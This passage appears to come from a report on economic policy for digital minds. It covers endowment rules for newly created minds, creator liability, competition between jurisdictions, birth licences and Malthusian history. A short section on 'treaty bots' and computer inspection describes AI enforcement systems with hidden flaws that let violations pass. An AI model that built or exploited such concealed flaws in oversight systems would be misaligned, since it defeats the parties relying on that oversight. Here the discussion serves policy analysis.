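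A falling average also reduces the endowment required for the next creation. B holds 10 and needs only 9.09 to create C, who needs only 8.33 to create D. Each newcomer starts with slightly more than the next endowment requires, so the chain never has to end. After ninety creations the average is 1. The nine bystanders still have 10 each, and the 91 minds in A's line share the other 10. Every creator in the line complied with the rule, so a share that the law recalculates at each creation does not guarantee a minimum.

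The inalienable trust proposed for the sufficiency rule would break this chain, because B couldn't pass its capital on. Only the original ten could pay for newcomers. If they pooled everything they had, they could endow 16 newcomers, making 26 minds in all with an average of 3.85.

The same limit is good for wages in the worked example. The 1,001st mind receives a thousandth of the energy sites, and the 2,001st receives a two-thousandth. Once there are about 2,700 minds, the shares given to new minds add up to all the sites, and the original owners have nothing left to give. The wage is then about 61, twice what an endowment of 600 secures when creators may take the whole wage.

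Better technology doesn't raise this limit. If it doubles the demand for labour, the sites double in value too, and each endowment is still the same fraction of them. The population can't go above 2,700, so the wage stays at 121 or more. Unlike a fixed endowment, an equal share becomes more expensive as prosperity rises, so population growth can't cancel the gain. The result assumes that the sites are the only form of wealth, so nobody can pay for newcomers by building something new.

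### Keeping a share, or saving for a new one

Although the rule is about equality, it has left A with nothing. A stricter version would require creators to keep an equal share for themselves as well. Only minds with about twice the average holding could then create another, so nobody could in a population of ten equal minds.

In an unequal population, this version lets rich minds divide their fortunes among new minds. Suppose one mind holds 55 and nine hold 5 each, so the average is again 10. The rich mind can create five newcomers, with endowments that fall from 10 to 7.1. It must then stop, because the 12.7 it has left is less than twice the new average of 6.7. No other mind qualifies, so the population stays at 15. The average has fallen by a third, but the gap between the richest mind and the poorest has shrunk from 50 to less than 8.

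Requiring newcomers to be funded from new savings would keep the average from falling. If A first saves an extra 10 and gives it to B, total wealth is 110 and all eleven minds hold 10. Strictly, A has to save just over 11, because the saving raises the average before B arrives. Olsaretti quotes an example from the philosopher Bruce Ackerman in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*. A million people on a spaceship have a million grains of manna, which stands for all resources. They may have two million children if they invest so that two million grains are ready when the children come of age.

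Under this version, population can grow only as fast as wealth, which could still be fast. In Hanson's model, output grew 90-fold in a decade while the workforce grew 2,900-fold. A savings requirement would rule out that much workforce growth.

It would be hard to tell which savings were new. A creator might hand over money they would have saved anyway, or use savings to buy an energy site from a neighbour, which wouldn't increase the total number of sites. Regulators would have to check that the money had paid for something that didn't exist before, such as a solar plant or more hardware.

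### Why wages can still fall

When the creator pays for the endowment, bystanders keep their property, but newcomers still compete with them for work. If the population in the worked example grows from 1,000 to 2,250, the wage falls from 100 to 67. For a bystander who owns a thousandth of the energy sites, rent rises from 100 to 150, so total income rises from 200 to 217. A bystander whose wealth is in loans that pay a fixed 100 a year also keeps all its property, but its total income falls from 200 to 167.

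A newcomer who arrives at that point and keeps its wage gets 67 from work and 67 from its average share of the sites, or 133 in all. That is much more than its running cost, but a third less than the original minds had when they were alone.

If creators are allowed to take the wage, the rule may not stop them from creating more minds. Without a trust, the required endowment can shrink along with the wage, much as it would under a sufficiency standard tied to wages.

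Suppose workers receive two thirds of all income and property owners one third. A creator then gives up only half as much in interest as it collects in wages, until the wage falls to 20. Below that, the newcomer needs part of its wage to pay for hardware, and creation stops being profitable at a wage of 10, the same as under free entry. The last newcomers have 5 from property and 5 from work, which leaves them at subsistence even though their shares equal the average.

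With the proportions reversed, a creator would give up 100 to collect 50, and nobody would make minds for profit at any population size. In the worked example, workers and site owners each get half of all income, so creators break even at every wage from 100 down to 10. If the law let creators take only half of each wage, creating minds would be profitable only where workers received more than two thirds of income.

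A trust would still limit creators who had run out of property to give. But if they could save the wages they collected and build new wealth with them, they could keep creating minds.

### What counts as a share?

These results depend on what the law counts as wealth. Creators who take other minds' wages own a valuable claim on those wages, which a strict definition would include. In the economy where workers get two thirds of income, including these claims raises the required endowment as creators collect more of them. When the population has doubled and creators own the wages of half of all minds, the interest on an average holding equals the wage, so creating more minds is no longer profitable.

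Equalising income would be stricter still. In the same economy, a mind with a wage of 100 and 50 from property has an income of 150 a year. Suppose the newcomer must also have 150 after its creator takes a share of its wage. If the creator takes nothing, the endowment must yield 50. If the creator takes the whole wage, it must yield 150. The creator loses 50 a year either way, so people would create a mind only if they wanted it for other reasons or could make one that earned much more than average.

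Philosophers have mostly debated shares of resources. Steiner and Vallentyne distinguish three versions. A law could equalise natural resources alone, or both natural resources and the things people have made. It could also take account of people's bodies and talents, so that someone with failing kidneys would have a claim to more property, but not to another person's kidney.

The first version would cost creators little in an economy like today's. If natural resources receive 5% of income and income per head is 200, a natural share yields 10 a year and is worth 200. Its value would be fairly stable. If the population and its equipment grew tenfold, each mind's share of land and energy sites would shrink by 90%, but its yearly rent would fall by only 11%, because demand from the larger economy would raise rents. A yield of 10 a year covers a mind's running cost, and the mind would need wages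 for everything else.

Counting talents toward a digital mind's equal share would be risky because the creator supplies them. Someone who copies a contract lawyer earning 100 a year could argue that her skills bring in 90 a year more than her running cost, so they are worth 1,800, which is nearly an equal share. Once her copies have brought the wage down to 10, it only covers her running cost, so her skills are worth nothing and she has lost nearly all of the share she started with.

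### Why should the creator pay?

Steiner and Vallentyne argue for creator liability from a version of libertarianism in which people fully own themselves and everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. If two people have 60 units of resources, each is entitled to 30. If one of them, A, uses up 20, A can't demand half of the remaining 40, because A's right is to an equal initial share and A has already used most of it. Steiner and Vallentyne think the same applies if A instead intentionally creates a third person. The other original person keeps 30, the newcomer is entitled to 30 like anyone else, and A has to give the newcomer A's entire share.

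They would divide the resources differently if nobody had chosen to create the newcomer. If a third person came into existence naturally, each of the three would be entitled to 20. Likewise, if ten people had appropriated 90 units and twenty more people simply appeared, each person's share would drop from 9 to 3, and the first ten would have to give up the excess or pay compensation. Existing people have to share with newcomers nobody chose to create, but A can't make a neighbour give up resources for someone A chose to create.

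Olsaretti sets out the two policies over three periods, with a child in the second and a grandchild in the third.

| Period | Everyone shares the cost | Parents pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults | 30 each | 30 each |
| A child arrives | 20 each | Non-parent 30, parent 0, child 30 |
| A grandchild arrives | 15 each | Non-parent 30, parent 0, child 0, grandchild 30 |

Each parent in the right-hand column pays 30, even though the average holding has fallen to 20 before the grandchild arrives. So the liability view is closer to a fixed endowment than to a share that the law keeps recalculating. The liability view still allows a long line of minds in which only the newest owns anything. Digital creators who give everything away might go on running for centuries with nothing, whereas human parents who do so will eventually die.

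The philosophers Eric Rakowski, Paula Casal and Andrew Williams also defend versions of this view, which Casal and Williams call Parental Provision. As Olsaretti explains it, the argument starts from a kind of egalitarianism in which people are responsible for their choices, and adds that a just state can't base its policies on a view of the good life that some reasonable people reject. The state therefore can't exempt parents from this responsibility on the ground that raising children is especially valuable, so it should treat having a child like any other expensive choice.

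*Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (Vallentyne 2002) gives an example that closely fits digital minds. If creators didn't have to cover the cost of their offspring's claims to equality, one person could clone millions of people whose lives were barely worth living. Everyone else would then have to transfer resources to them until the whole society was poor. Vallentyne finds it grossly implausible that anyone should be allowed to do this.

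Under Vallentyne's theory, creators owe this payment to the rest of society. They owe their offspring only a life worth living, because someone whose life is good but below average is still better off than if they had never existed. The theory also does not protect wages. Creators must compensate others if their offspring violate people's rights or add to the burdens of equality, but a newcomer who drives down the price of legal work does neither.

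Olsaretti rejects Parental Provision, but she notes that its defenders should hold parents liable only for net losses, since it would be implausible to charge them when non-parents gain overall. On that view, the bystander whose site income rose faster than its wage fell would have no complaint. She also points out that when the state funds everyone's pension from the next generation's taxes, it shares the benefits of children, so fairness to parents may require it to share the costs too. A state that taxed digital minds to pay for public services would face a similar demand from their creators.

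Creators may also be unable to pay. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that the newcomer still has its claim, and that the rest of society must provide the share. Suppose A, who has already given away all 30 units, creates a second newcomer. The bystander and the first newcomer would have to share their 60 units with it, leaving each of the three with 20. This recreates the common fund and all its incentives, unless the law collects the endowment before allowing the creation.

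### Could only the rich create?

A rule that requires creators to give each new mind an average share favours those who already have at least that much. If creators must also keep an average share for themselves, only minds with at least twice the average can create another.

Vallentyne considers the same objection on behalf of poor parents. Some are poor because of choices they made after an equal start, and Vallentyne sees nothing wrong with their bearing the consequences. Others had poor prospects from the beginning. An egalitarian society would already owe them help, and it would count the cost of providing for children when working out how much. In principle, then, the rule wouldn't leave them worse off overall.

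This reply works only where people actually receive that help. Thoma (2012), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*, argues that the case for making parents pay assumes a just starting point. In an unequal society, charging disadvantaged parents the full cost of giving a child equal prospects is too harsh, so the community should cover some of it.

Thoma's objection would be strong if a state adopted equal shares late. If the state had used the bare-running-cost rule for years, most minds would have started with nothing. Only the few who owned property could afford to create new minds, and they would own it mainly because they came first. The state could meet the objection by giving existing minds their shares before charging anyone for new minds' shares, though the early owners would have to pay for this.

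Subsidising births is much riskier for digital minds than for human families. If the state paid for each existing mind to create one new mind, and newcomers got the same allowance, the population would double every round. Ten rounds would turn 1,000 minds into more than a million. A single subsidy shared by each original mind and all its descendants would avoid this. Poor minds could also pool their savings to create one newcomer jointly, which would spread the cost without giving anyone a reason to create extra claimants.

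The table compares the rules in the worked example, where running cost is 10, property returns 5%, and each of the 1,000 original minds starts with a wage of 100 and wealth of 2,000. It assumes that creators may take all of a newcomer's wage except what the newcomer needs to cover its running cost.

| Rule | Wage when creation stops | Average wealth per mind | Population | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
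| Bare running cost | 10 | 200, though newcomers may own nothing | 100,000 | Workers, through lower wages |
| Sufficiency (600, in trust) | 30 | 600 | 11,100 | Creators at first, then new minds through the wages they hand over; other workers through lower wages |
| Equal share of rent, from a common fund | 5 | 100, held in common | 400,000 | Site owners through tax, and everyone who draws on the fund |
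| Equal share, paid by the creator, no trust | Anywhere from 100 to 10 | From 2,000 to 200 | From 1,000 to 100,000 | The creator's own line, and other workers through lower wages |
| Equal share, paid by the creator, in trust | 61 or more | About 1,200 or more | At most 2,700 | Creators, who give up property for a claim on wages; other workers through lower wages |

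## Could endowment rules survive evasion and competition?

The worked example assumes that every creator obeys the same law. Suppose instead that two neighbouring regions have equal energy sites and the same wage curve. The first requires an endowment of 600 and lets creators take the whole wage, so it has settled at 11,100 minds and a wage of 30. The second has no endowment rule, and its wage is 10. If employers can hire across the border, nobody in the first region will pay 30 for legal work that costs 10 next door. Creators in the second region will make about 88,900 more minds to do that work. Together, the two regions will then have 200,000 minds, as many as if neither had a rule.

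The 11,100 endowed minds still get their 30 a year from property, and the creators who were collecting the minds' wages bear the loss. But the rule hasn't prevented any births.

Hanson made a similar point about minimum wages for emulations when he told io9 that a jurisdiction could enforce them but might be at a disadvantage in a very competitive world. The higher the legal wage, the more eagerly businesses would use hidden copies to evade it, and stopping them might take draconian enforcement. He expected that if most countries were slow and cautious about the first emulations, the new economy would grow in the few places that welcomed it, and those places would soon dominate the world. In 1994 he had argued that a ban on uploading would only delay it unless there were a world government or strong agreements between countries.

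A delay could still matter a great deal. Hanson thinks a typical emulated office worker might run a thousand times faster than a human, so such minds would experience a ten-year delay as ten thousand years. But computers would keep improving in the meantime, and Hanson expects a delayed transition to be more sudden and more unequal. If the endowment rule collapsed after running cost had fallen from 10 to 2.5, free entry would increase the first region's population from 11,100 minds to 1.6 million.

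The first region could defend its wage by charging employers 20 a year for each foreign mind they hire. That might work for legal advice, but for finished goods the customs office would have to know how many minds had worked on them. The region would also need to apply its endowment rule to minds arriving from abroad. Otherwise a creator could make a mind abroad and send it home over ordinary communication lines, much as some European couples once married abroad to avoid having to prove their means. Turning away minds that arrive without an endowment would penalise them for their creators' choices.

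### How fast could an unregulated region grow?

Suppose a region with 1% of world output rejects the rule and grows by 45% a year, the rate in Hanson's model of machine workers. The table shows the region's share of world output for three growth rates in the rest of the world.

| Growth elsewhere | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 87% |
| 20% | 6% | 31% |
| 40% | 1.4% | 2% |

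(These figures compound once a year. With continuous compounding, as in Hanson's model, the 20% would be 36%.)

The alarming first row fits a ban on machine workers better than an endowment rule, because growth of 5% is roughly what Hanson's model gives without any machine workers. An endowment rule would cover only minds whose interests matter morally, so a country could still build any number of unconscious programs. The rule might slow growth only a little if those programs could do most of the work, but it could slow growth a lot if the best workers all turned out to be conscious.

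The illustration also assumes that the fast region can get the resources it needs. Its output rises 41-fold in ten years. If its energy sites were fixed, as in the worked example, that would take about 1,700 times as many minds, because output in that example rises only with the square root of the population. The region would have to buy energy and hardware from the countries it was overtaking, and they could refuse to sell. They could also buy shares in its firms, and part of its income would then belong to them.

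New territory would weaken a trade embargo. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most of the resources in the Solar System lie beyond Earth, and that a society with access to them could quickly grow far larger than the others. They think a race to grow until one side has overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than an immediate attack. An agreement on endowments would therefore have to cover space colonies, or be part of a wider agreement on who may claim resources in space.

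History gives some support to the worry. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farmers displaced hunter-gatherers even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Farming fed more people per acre, and the larger groups tended to win fights over land. Industrialisation later raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and turned it from a politically marginal country into a leading military power.

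But a smaller economy can often resist a larger one. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. Many countries also keep rules that seem to hold them back economically, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power. Assadi warns that their ability to keep such rules may depend on present wealth and on technology changing too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient practices.

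### Could governments agree on a rule?

The most direct answer to competition between jurisdictions is to have only one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom argues there, and more fully in *The Future of Human Evolution*, that such an authority could change which traits help a population to multiply, and so keep competition from leading to a future nobody wanted. A worldwide endowment rule would be one way to do this, since willingness to work for bare running cost would no longer be enough to get a mind copied.

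Bostrom also says that a singleton could be a moral code rather than a government, if the code required its followers to favour one another and enough agents adopted it for outsiders to gain by joining. Countries with endowment rules could try this by trading freely with each other and taxing everyone else. The arrangement would have to include most of the world's customers or suppliers of hardware, because one country achieves little if its employers can hire elsewhere, as the two-region example shows.

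Assadi gives a small example of cooperation without a central enforcer. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. It probably helped that a fisher could see who was in the wrong place, whereas a government can't easily see what another country's computers are doing. States could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke the agreement, as some researchers have proposed for environmental treaties, but that would discourage cheating only if somebody could detect it.

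Bostrom and Shulman suggest using "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two countries that distrust each other might build one together, or the less skilled country might design it and the more skilled one inspect it. Building it together fails if one country can hide a flaw from the other, and the second method fails if the less skilled country can't build a capable enough system.

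Hidden flaws in treaty bots are a practical danger. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote innocent-looking software for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. If treaty bots resembled today's machine-learning systems, even their makers might not understand them well enough to rule out such tricks.

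### Inspecting computers

Any agreement would depend on knowing which computers were running minds. Hanson imagines most emulations living in a few huge, hot cities, which would be hard to hide. Small groups on private machines would be much harder to find, especially if they used cryptography.

In the worked example, a hidden mind earns 30 a year and costs 10 to run, so its creator gains 20. If inspectors catch one hidden mind in twenty each year, the fine must be at least 400 to make hiding unprofitable. Under the equal-share rule with a trust, where the wage is 61, the fine must exceed 1,000. The rules that keep wages highest therefore need the toughest enforcement. Some evasion would be tolerable, though, since it would take about 780 hidden minds to lower the wage from 30 to 29.

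Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. One reason, apart from wages, is that someone could imprison or torture a mind inside a computer without anyone noticing. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it works.

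This is better than letting officials browse private files, but it is still a drastic power. A digital mind's hardware holds its memories and thoughts, so inspecting it could be much more intrusive than searching someone's home. Bostrom and Shulman accept that regulators may have to monitor even an AI's private thoughts, because an AI might create other minds inside its own and abuse them. How much the inspector keeps private also depends on what the government defines as a crime, so a government that outlawed dissent could use the same inspectors to find it.

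They also propose giving illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds. This would discourage people from making copies for their votes, but it wouldn't deter an employer who wanted cheap lawyers and didn't care whether they could vote. It would also leave blameless minds with fewer rights because of how they came to exist. Making the creator fund the copies' endowments would be fairer where the creator could pay.

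Concentrated power may be the most serious drawback. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better technology for coordination could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow, and they want several groups in society to jointly supervise any AI security force. Bostrom says that if a singleton turns bad, so does the whole civilisation. Today people can emigrate from a badly run state, other states can overtake it, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. An authority strong enough to stop creators from moving abroad could probably stop dissidents too. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, though a bad singleton would have no reason to do so.

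### Birth licences

A state could limit the number of new minds directly instead of making each one expensive. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed something similar for humans in 1964. Each girl would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population steady, divided into units of a tenth of a child. Anyone could buy or sell units, and a woman with ten could legally have one child. Boulding thought this would gradually equalise incomes, because the rich would buy units and spend their money on large families.

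de la Croix and Gosseries (2006), in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*, tested this idea with an economic model. Each adult gets the same number of free permits and gives one up for each birth. The price adjusts until average family size matches the government's target. Boulding was right about the direction of payments only if permits are expensive. Poorer families start with more children, so when permits are cheap they buy them from the rich. When the price is high enough, the poor have fewer children than the rich and sell their spare permits to them.

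They then used data from 158 countries, treating each country as a family. Lowering the average from 1.38 children per person to 1.2 made permits cheap enough that trading favoured rich countries, while lowering it to 1 made trading favour poor ones. In both cases, poor countries gained more overall than rich ones, mainly because people with fewer children had more time to work. The model assumes that fines deter everyone from having unlicensed children. De la Croix and Gosseries add that the fines must not fall on the children.

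Boulding's licence scheme would need a different design for digital minds, because it relies on deaths to keep the population steady. If minds could run indefinitely and each new one came with a licence to create another, the population could double every round. The state would have to issue new licences only when it wanted the population to grow. As with an endowment, a mind's licence shouldn't go back to its creator when the mind ends.

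Permits also differ in who gains. Suppose the state caps the population in the worked example at 11,100 and has no endowment rule. The wage is 30 and running cost is 10, so a permit lets its holder collect 20 a year and is worth 400. A creator who buys one can recover the price by taking all of the new mind's wage except its running cost. The endowment rule of 600 gives the same population and wage, but the new mind has 30 a year to live on. A cap protects workers' wages, but it protects the new mind's income only if the law also limits what the creator may take.

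### When is a price better than a quota?

If lawmakers knew exactly how many minds people wanted to create, they could reach any population by setting either a price or a quantity. The choice matters when they might be wrong. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) takes a standard rule from pollution control and extends it to jurisdictions that act strategically towards one another. Under this rule, a jurisdiction should set a price if the benefit of cutting one more unit changes less steeply than the cost of cutting it, and a quantity if the benefit changes more steeply. The rule helps a country choose between the two but gives it no reason to consider workers beyond its borders.

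If lost wages are the only harm considered, the rule favours a price over a quota. One more mind costs existing workers a total of 50 a year when there are 1,000 minds, and only 15 when there are 11,100. There is no threshold beyond which an extra mind suddenly does much more harm, so overshooting the target isn't a disaster. A quota that was too tight would prevent valuable work and, if good lives count in favour of creating minds, many good lives too.

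Some harms do have a threshold. Suppose the electricity grid fails above 20,000 minds, and demand for labour unexpectedly doubles. With an endowment of 600, creators will expand the population from 11,100 towards 44,400. If it doubles every month, it will pass 20,000 before the first month is over. A quota of 11,100 would prevent this, and the wage would rise to 60 instead. Elections and public safety nets might also need a firm limit. (The equal-share rule with a trust already works somewhat like a quota.)

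A state could combine the two by requiring an endowment of 600 and capping the population at 20,000. At the original level of demand, the endowment requirement would stop creation at 11,100, so permits would be worthless. If demand doubled, the cap would hold the wage at about 45. Creators would give up 30 a year in interest to collect that 45, so they would pay about 290 for a permit. The state could auction the permits and use the money to endow the hidden minds whose creators were too poor to pay.

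## Did human populations live at subsistence, and how did they leave it?

An endowment rule is meant to keep population growth from using up every gain in income. Economic historians have tested whether human population growth did this before industrialisation, by comparing countries and by following England over six centuries. They find good evidence that more people meant lower wages, but much weaker evidence that higher wages quickly led to more people. Copying digital minds would speed up this second effect.

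### Did better land make people richer?

If the Malthusian account is right, countries with good soil or advanced technology should have ended up with more people, but not richer people. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this prediction for the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

In their version of the model, adults spend a fixed share of their income on children, so richer adults raise more of them. For simplicity, each child has one parent, and the population stops growing when each adult raises exactly one surviving child. Income therefore settles at the cost of raising a child divided by the share of income spent on children. If a child costs 100 and adults spend a quarter of their income on children, income settles at 400. Better soil doesn't change this figure, but doubling the cost of a child to 200 would raise it to 800. An endowment rule aims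 for the same effect, although the creator of a digital mind might get the money back, which these parents never do.

Ashraf and Galor measured land productivity by combining the percentage of arable land with an index of soil and climate. Technology was harder to measure because a dense population may invent more, which would make technology a result of density. As a proxy, they used how long ago people in each country took up farming, since early farmers had a head start in writing and transport. As a further check, they looked at how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication each region had in prehistory. These species affected when farming began but, they argue, had no other influence on population thousands of years later.

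The table shows what a 1% increase in each factor went with in 1500, in the 31 countries that have income estimates.

| | Population density | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Land productivity | 0.58% higher | 0.04% higher |
| Years since farming began | 1.34% higher | 0.16% higher |

On these figures, a country with land twice as productive would have been 50% more densely populated and only 3% richer. Neither income effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few countries, the true effect of an early start in farming on income could be as high as about 0.4%. The results therefore show that density responded much more than income did, but not whether income responded at all.

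The population figures are a bigger problem. They come from a popular atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) argues that most of the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. The atlas gives populations for Burma back to 400 BCE, although the earliest count its compilers mention dates from 1783. For 35% of countries, they assumed the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000.

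McEvedy and Jones also seem to have based many of their population estimates on how many people they thought a country's economy could support. A researcher who finds dense populations on good land may therefore be rediscovering the compilers' assumptions. Ashraf and Galor got similar results from Angus Maddison's population estimates, but Guinnane points out that Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for these centuries. Nobody can rerun the test with correct figures, because they don't exist for most countries. The comparison between countries fits the Malthusian account but supports it less strongly than the statistics suggest.

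### English wages after the Black Death

The plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 provided a test of the theory because it killed people but left land, buildings, tools and livestock intact. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) estimate that it killed 30% to 50% of the population of Europe and the Middle East within five years. A city's death rate was almost unrelated to its size, density or trade, so the plague comes unusually close to a natural experiment.

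Survivors of the Black Death in England first became poorer, although the Malthusian model predicts that they would become richer because each had more land to work. Crops went unharvested, prices rose by 27% in two years while the law held down money wages, and real wages (what those wages could buy) fell by about 20%. Real wages then rose strongly until 1400, but output per head rose more slowly. The smaller population also meant smaller markets and less trade, so workers could specialise less, which probably offset part of the benefit of having more land.

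In northern Italy, by contrast, wages and output per head rose by similar amounts over the next fifty years. In Spain, both fell until the end of the century. Spain already had plenty of land for its people, so losing workers disrupted farming and trade without relieving any shortage. Similarly, adding digital minds would lower wages through crowding only if something they needed, such as energy sites, was scarce.

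### How strongly did wages affect population?

In the Malthusian account, a fall in population raises wages, and higher wages then make the population grow until wages fall again. A rise in wages after a plague confirms only the first part. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated both parts for England between 1250 and 1870, using the wages of unskilled building workers and population estimates.

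Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If workers had become more productive, the same number of people would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity didn't grow before about 1600.

They express the relationship as an equation in logarithms:

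*w* = *φ* + *a* − *αl*

The wage *w* rises with productivity *a* and falls with the number of workers *l*, and *φ* is a constant. They found the slope *α* by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, since the Black Death caused most of the change between those decades. They skipped the 1350s because landlords were then trying to hold wages down by law. The slope is 0.70, so doubling the number of workers would lower the wage by 38%. In this report's worked example of a digital economy, doubling the population lowers the wage by 29%.

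The method assumes that employers paid workers what they added to output. If employers had always underpaid by the same proportion, the results would be the same. But if underpayment gradually shrank, the estimate of productivity growth would be too high, because it would include the resulting rise in pay.

To estimate how wages affected population, Bouscasse and colleagues built a fuller model that separates the effect of income on population growth from the effect of shocks such as plague. Plagues kept returning after the Black Death, and other misfortunes held the population down until about 1500, so the slow recovery doesn't prove that population responded slowly to higher wages.

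Even after allowing for these shocks, doubling real income raised population growth by only three to six percentage points per decade. In the main version of the model, the 161% rise in wages between 1270 and 1440 added just 3% per decade to the population.

The main version assumes that people worked the same number of days each year, and its margin of error is wide enough to include no response. In a second version, which uses estimates of how the number of working days changed, the response is about three times as strong and clearly above zero. Historians disagree about how much that number changed, so it is hard to choose between the two versions.

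#### How quickly did incomes return to their resting level?

Economists often describe how fast income returns to its resting level by the half-life, the time it takes for half the gap to close. For England before industrialisation, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a half-life of 356 years if working days were constant and 115 years if they varied. They cite earlier estimates of 107 and 431 years.

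England may have converged unusually slowly. *Speed of convergence in a Malthusian world* (Deseau, 2024) compares nine European economies between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries, and estimates a half-life of convergence of about 230 years for England but only 20 for Sweden. These figures depend a good deal on the method, since Deseau's 2023 draft gave 112 years for England.

The table shows what these speeds would mean for a population that started with twice its resting income and suffered no further shocks.

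| Estimate | Half-life | Income after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (Deseau) | 20 years | 2% above resting level |
| England, working days vary (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 115 years | 46% above |
| England (Deseau) | 230 years | 67% above |
| England, working days constant (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 356 years | 77% above |

In all the English cases, people born a century after the shock would still have been much better off than at the resting level. This is consistent with Ashraf and Galor's results, because the countries they compared had been farming for thousands of years, long enough for even a weak population response to fill good land with people.

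### Why resting incomes differed

Nineteenth-century writers spoke of an "iron law of wages" that kept workers at bare subsistence. But a population could stop growing while its members earned well above subsistence, as England's did around 1400. Incomes also differed between societies. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* estimates that northern Italy had the highest incomes in Europe in 1300, and that the Netherlands and Belgium were among the richest countries in 1600.

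One reason for such differences is that steady technical progress raises the income at which a population settles. Growing productivity pushes wages up while the growing population pushes them down, and the two balance at a higher wage when progress is faster. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the resting wage (in logarithms) is:

*w̄* = *μ*/(*αγ*) + constant

Here *μ* is the growth rate of productivity, *α* measures how much land matters in production, and *γ* measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With their values for pre-industrial England, productivity growth of 3% per decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6% quadruples it. This could explain how places such as Song China and the Dutch Republic stayed prosperous for generations before industrialisation. When progress stopped, wages would have fallen back over several centuries.

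The constant in the formula depends on birth and death rates, which in turn depend on conditions such as hygiene, violence and contraception. Late marriage raised incomes by reducing births, and disease raised them by killing people. In another paper on the plague, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama report an argument by the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth that the Black Death permanently raised incomes in parts of Europe by making towns grow. Survivors had more money to spend on goods made in towns, so more people moved there. Towns were deadlier than the countryside, so this slowed population growth and kept incomes higher.

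Deaths would do little to raise the wages of digital minds. Disease raised human incomes because it took parents many years to replace the people who died. If a power failure wiped out half of all digital minds, their creators could restore them from backups as soon as the power came back. Under free entry, only something that made creators unwilling or unable to replace the lost minds would keep wages up.

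### How did England escape?

England began to escape subsistence before its families became smaller. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by about 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. This was slow by modern standards, but population growth responded only weakly to higher wages, so wages could still rise. However, wages stagnated for much of the eighteenth century while the population grew quickly.

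Land also became less important to production. Coal replaced wood and animal feed as a source of energy, so an economy with a fixed amount of land could support many more workers. A 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% in 1760, but by only 0.29% in 1860. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and wages were rising by the end of that period.

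In one calculation, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually have made wages 18 times as high as in an economy without growth, even if people had kept having more children as they got richer. Incomes might therefore have risen without the fall in birth rates, though that fall helped to keep them high.

Population growth can also speed up technical progress. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* finds that in the half-century before Germany's unification in 1871, technical progress roughly offset the downward pressure that population growth put on wages. One possible reason is that a larger population allows more specialisation and spreads new techniques faster. Growth in the number of digital minds could also speed up progress, especially if many worked in research.

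But an escape from subsistence like England's would help digital minds less if they rented their hardware, because their rent would rise along with their wages. When English wages rose, workers kept some of the increase after paying for food and lodging.

### Why did families get smaller?

The demographic transition is the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. In most countries death rates fell first, so the population grew rapidly until birth rates followed. In western Europe, birth rates fell mainly in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Richer people no longer had more surviving children, and often had fewer, which removed the link between income and population that the Malthusian model depends on.

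Researchers still disagree about why this happened. The main explanations are the cost of raising and educating children, falling child mortality, contraception and changing norms. They may all have contributed, but few of them would apply to minds that creators can copy as adults.

#### Schooling and the cost of children

As technology advanced, education became more valuable, which gave parents a reason to have fewer children and invest more in each. Economists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of children. It is central to unified growth theory, which aims to explain the Malthusian era and the modern growth that followed in a single framework, and which Galor (2004) surveys in *From Stagnation to Growth*. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may already have weakened the response of population growth to income in England earlier, if parents spent extra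 income on their existing children instead of having more.

Raising children also takes parents' time. As wages rise, parents give up more income for each hour of childcare, so a child can become more expensive even if food and clothing get cheaper.

None of this would make copying expensive. A copy of a trained lawyer already knows the law, and nobody has to stay at home to look after it. Creators who care about their copies might still choose quality over quantity and make one well-funded mind that runs fast instead of ten poor ones. An investor would do so only if the fast mind earned more than the ten for the same money.

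An endowment rule would in effect require the creators of digital minds to pay a cost that human parents began to pay voluntarily, at least where the creators couldn't recover the endowment.

#### Child mortality

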